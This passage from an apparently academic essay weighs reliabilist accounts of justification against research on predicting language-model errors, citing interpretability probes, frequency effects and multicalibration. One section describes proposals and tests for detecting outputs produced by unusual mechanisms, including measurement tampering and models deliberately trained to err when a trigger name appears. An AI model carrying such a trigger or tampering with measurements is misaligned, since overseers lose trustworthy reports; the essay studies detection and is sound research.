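Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each cell gives the score for familiar questions, then the score for changed ones. Confidence and counterfactual simulation had several versions, so their cells give scores for the best version.

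| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Classifier at end of question | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, with another currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Two people, with Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Cities, in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
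| Exam questions, with a misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, with longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.85 |

On familiar questions, the classifier at the end of the question did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. But when the currency symbol changed, the classifier's score for prices fell almost to chance, while counterfactual simulation's score fell only a little. Huang and colleagues tried ten such changes, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of them. Its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average.

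In a further experiment with cities, the question began with two solved examples, both about cities in the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. Huang and colleagues conclude that many internal signals correlate with correct answers in familiar cases, but that only those the model uses to produce its answers remain reliable in unfamiliar ones.

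This is good evidence that knowing the mechanism can help, but the conditions were favourable. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate, and someone had already worked out an algorithm for each task. They knew least about how the model answers exam questions, since questions on law and algebra have little in common except their format. On that task, confidence did slightly better than the mechanism when the questions were familiar.

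Half the answers in the test were also wrong, which makes it hard to tell from the scores how well a detector would work in ordinary use. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a detector flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers along with 135 of the right ones. Of the 795 answers it doesn't flag, 765 (96%) are right. Of the 205 it flags, only 135 (66%) are right. A reliabilist who requires at least 95% of answers to be right could then trust the unflagged answers, but not the model's answers as a whole.

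A true description of a mechanism can also be of little use for predicting errors. Huang and colleagues found internal values in early layers that passed the swapping test very well but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest that if two places in a network pass the swapping test equally well, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts errors. This could help researchers choose among the many rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, but only in networks that make mistakes.

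### Signals that a name is familiar

Checking for known intermediate values doesn't work for questions with no known algorithm. A more general signal would be whether the model has any information about the person or thing in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some sparse autoencoder features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones.

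These features affect how the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline to answer nearly all of them. When they strengthened the "known" feature and asked about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the model invented facts about him.

The separation between known and unknown names probably looks cleaner than it is, because Ferrando and colleagues left out names about which the model got only some facts right. They also looked for a feature that could separate right answers from wrong ones when the model did answer. The best one in Gemma 2B scored 0.73 on the same measure as the scores above. It is clearly better than guessing but would miss many errors.

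A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread (2025) suggests how such a signal can fail. Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default for any question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it outputs an apology that it can't find a record of him.

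But when researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer, so these features seem to have helped cause the error. The researchers caution that they often had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect, and that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

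A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. The type "answers about familiar names" includes both Karpathy's profession and the titles of his papers, and the model could be much more reliable about one than the other. A user who could see that the signal was weak might have been wary of the answer, but a single example doesn't show how often weak signals accompany errors.

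Researchers can instead train detectors directly on examples of errors. In 2025 Oscar Obeso, Ferrando and others trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. These classifiers did better than some slower methods, including one that compares several answers to the same question. But Huang and colleagues tested classifiers that were also trained on examples of errors, and several did much worse when the questions changed. A detector that scores well on familiar text may therefore still be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

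### Predicting errors from the training task

Researchers can also predict some errors without looking inside a model. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from how models of the time were trained, which was mainly to predict the next word of Internet text. They inferred that such a model should do better when the task, the question or the right answer is common in that text, even if the task has a fixed procedure and frequency shouldn't matter.

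Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks supported this. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, though both are equally easy to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

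Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reduced some of these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It formed acronyms from the second letters of words just as well as from the first letters, the more common task. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. Differences between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter.

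Other work found similar patterns in models that don't reason before answering. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that models performed differently on a shift of 3, another common one, than on other shifts. GPT-4o sometimes wrote out every step correctly and still gave the wrong message, so checking the steps wouldn't have caught those errors. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that instructions with an explicit strategy helped most with the rarer shifts. All these results come from older models, and the effects may be smaller in newer ones.

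Ku and colleagues classify McCoy's argument as an analysis at Marr's top level, because it starts from the problem the model was trained to solve. The argument's ability to predict errors counts against the view that the description closest to the machinery must be the best guide to them. However, it predicts only which of two groups of answers will be worse, not by how much or which particular answers will be wrong.

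Users can't apply all of it either. Someone who asks a model to decode a message can use the type "messages with a rare shift", because she can see whether the shift is rare, but she can't see whether the right answer is an unlikely sentence. The output doesn't help her much, because a model that drifts towards likely text can produce a wrong answer that looks ordinary, as GPT-4 did with its sentence about the apocalypse.

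### The same reasons as before

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems in line with people's intentions, proposed judging a particular output by whether it came about for the same reasons as outputs that people have already checked.

Suppose a model predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will show. In every case that people have checked, the picture showed the diamond because the diamond was there. A thief could produce the same picture by taping a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The model would make the same prediction in both cases, but would presumably compute it differently. Researchers would therefore find an explanation of the model's outputs in the checked cases and flag any new output that this explanation doesn't cover. The explanation could be too complicated for people to follow, provided a computer could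 work with it.

We can read counterfactual simulation as a simple version of this proposal, since it checks whether a new answer depends on the same intermediate value as answers already known to be right. Under both, a false output could pass if the model produced it in the usual way, for example because it had firmly learned that a city is in the wrong country. Reliabilists should welcome this, because they want to allow for outputs that are justified but false.

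The generality problem also applies to "the same reasons". Hardly any two outputs have the same explanation if it includes the individual numbers inside the network, so the test would flag nearly everything. If the explanation is only that the network computed the output from its input, the test would flag nothing. One principled way to limit the detail could be to choose the most detailed explanation that still covers almost all of a fresh set of trusted cases, though someone would still have to choose those cases and decide how many false alarms to accept.

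Tests of the idea have had mixed results. In 2023 Redwood Research, another non-profit, built collections of cases in which someone might have tampered with a measurement. Its techniques for detecting this beat simple methods on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI trained models to make systematic errors when a particular name appeared in the question, and its detectors worked better on some tasks than on others. In much of this work, researchers look for statistically unusual activity, which is easier than explaining the trusted cases, so the results don't show how well the full proposal would work.

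### Does reliability collapse into truth again?

Suppose an output's relevant type is the one that best predicts errors. The best conceivable predictor is whether the output is true, so an output would count as reliable exactly when it is true, as it did under Beebe's rule. Salmon's ban on factors defined by the outcome doesn't prevent this if a network always gives the same answer to the same question, because we can still sort its outputs by the exact question.

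A better remedy is to require people to find the predictor using some cases and test it on others. A list of past questions that marks the wrong answers is perfectly accurate for those questions but can't be used to predict errors on new ones. If mechanism A got 58 + 67 wrong, the list gives us no reason to expect an error on 57 + 68. A predictor based on the length of the sum would do better on new sums, even though it makes some mistakes about old ones.

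This requirement still allows some types with a reliability near 100% or 0%. When Huang and colleagues changed the names to Chinese ones, counterfactual simulation ranked right answers above wrong ones with a score of 0.997. A suitable cut-off on that ranking would separate the answers into a group that is almost all true and a group that is almost all false. This resembles the collapse but is much less troubling, because anyone with access to the network can run the check before she knows whether an answer is right, whereas she can't put an answer into Beebe's class of true beliefs until she knows that it's true.

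A predictor could also succeed without describing the process. A pocket calculator predicts every error in a model's sums, so "sums that agree with the calculator" is a perfectly reliable type. But that type includes lucky guesses, which reliabilists don't want to count as justified, so they can fairly insist that the type must describe how the model produced the output. A user who only wants the right sum should still use the calculator, so the best advice for her and the best theory of justification can differ.

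The harder difficulty is that the best predictor isn't the same for everyone. Confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did on examples from Vietnam, but less well on examples from Suriname. The choice of description therefore depends on which examples are tested. It also depends on whether people can see inside the model and, like the choice of the shortest description, on how much evidence they have. An old output could therefore become less justified just because someone invented a better detector. A reliabilist could define the relevant type by the best predictor that anyone could ever find, but then we would rarely know which type that was.

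### One figure that is right for many groups

The scores in these experiments measure only how well a method ranks answers. A method that assigned 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but comparing those numbers with a 90% threshold would be meaningless because they don't match the actual success rates. That comparison requires calibrated confidence, which means that answers given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time.

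Confidence can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about some kinds of answer. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, partly because a score that is accurate for a whole population can be inaccurate for minorities within it. Someone first chooses a large family of groups, which may overlap. Then, for every group in the family and every stated confidence v:

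difference between v and the share of right answers among the group's members with confidence v ≤ a small tolerance

This could let a reliabilist avoid choosing a single type. In the invented adding model, for example, the groups are short sums, long sums, sums done by mechanism A and sums done by mechanism B, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points.

| | Short sum by A | Short sum by B | Long sum by A | Long sum by B |
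|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 99.5% | 96% | 40% | 73% |
| Stated confidence at the start | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| After correcting for length | 98.8% | 98.8% | 62% | 62% |
| After correcting for mechanism | 98.8% | 98.8% | 40% | 73% |

We start with a confidence of 85% for every sum, which is right overall but wrong for short and long sums separately. Correcting for length gives 98.8% for short sums and 62% for long ones. Among the long sums, mechanism A is right 40% of the time and mechanism B 73% of the time, so we correct for mechanism there too. Among the short sums, the accuracy of both mechanisms is within 3 points of 98.8%, so we can stop.

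Unlike in Wunderlich's lists, each sum now has one figure, which is accurate whether a critic groups the sums by length or by mechanism. The figures for A's sums average about 87%, close to A's overall success rate of 87.6%, but no one has to apply that overall rate to A's long sums. The example also shows a specific use for interpretability, since correcting for mechanism requires knowing which mechanism computed each sum.

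Someone must still choose the family of groups. If the family includes the group whose only member is 58 + 67, the stated confidence for that sum must be 0%, which brings back the single-case problem. Multicalibration methods avoid this by limiting the family to groups that are simple to identify and by ignoring very small ones, but people have to set both limits.

Success rates are also hard to measure precisely in small groups. Mechanism A got 20 of its 50 long sums right, but a mechanism with a true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 54% could easily have done the same. The figures hold only while the success rates within each group stay the same. If a new user asks mostly long sums, the figures of 40% and 73% for long sums still apply, but if she writes her sums in an unfamiliar format that makes both mechanisms less accurate, the figures will be too high until someone measures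 again.

Finally, two sets of figures can both meet the standard but lead to different conclusions about whether a particular output is reliable. We gave B's short sums a success rate of 98.8%, but we could have used their actual rate of 96%, which is also within the tolerance. If we trust only answers that are at least 97% reliable, we would trust a short sum by B using the first figure but not the second. A smaller tolerance would settle this case, but it would take more data, and the same problem could arise with smaller differences.
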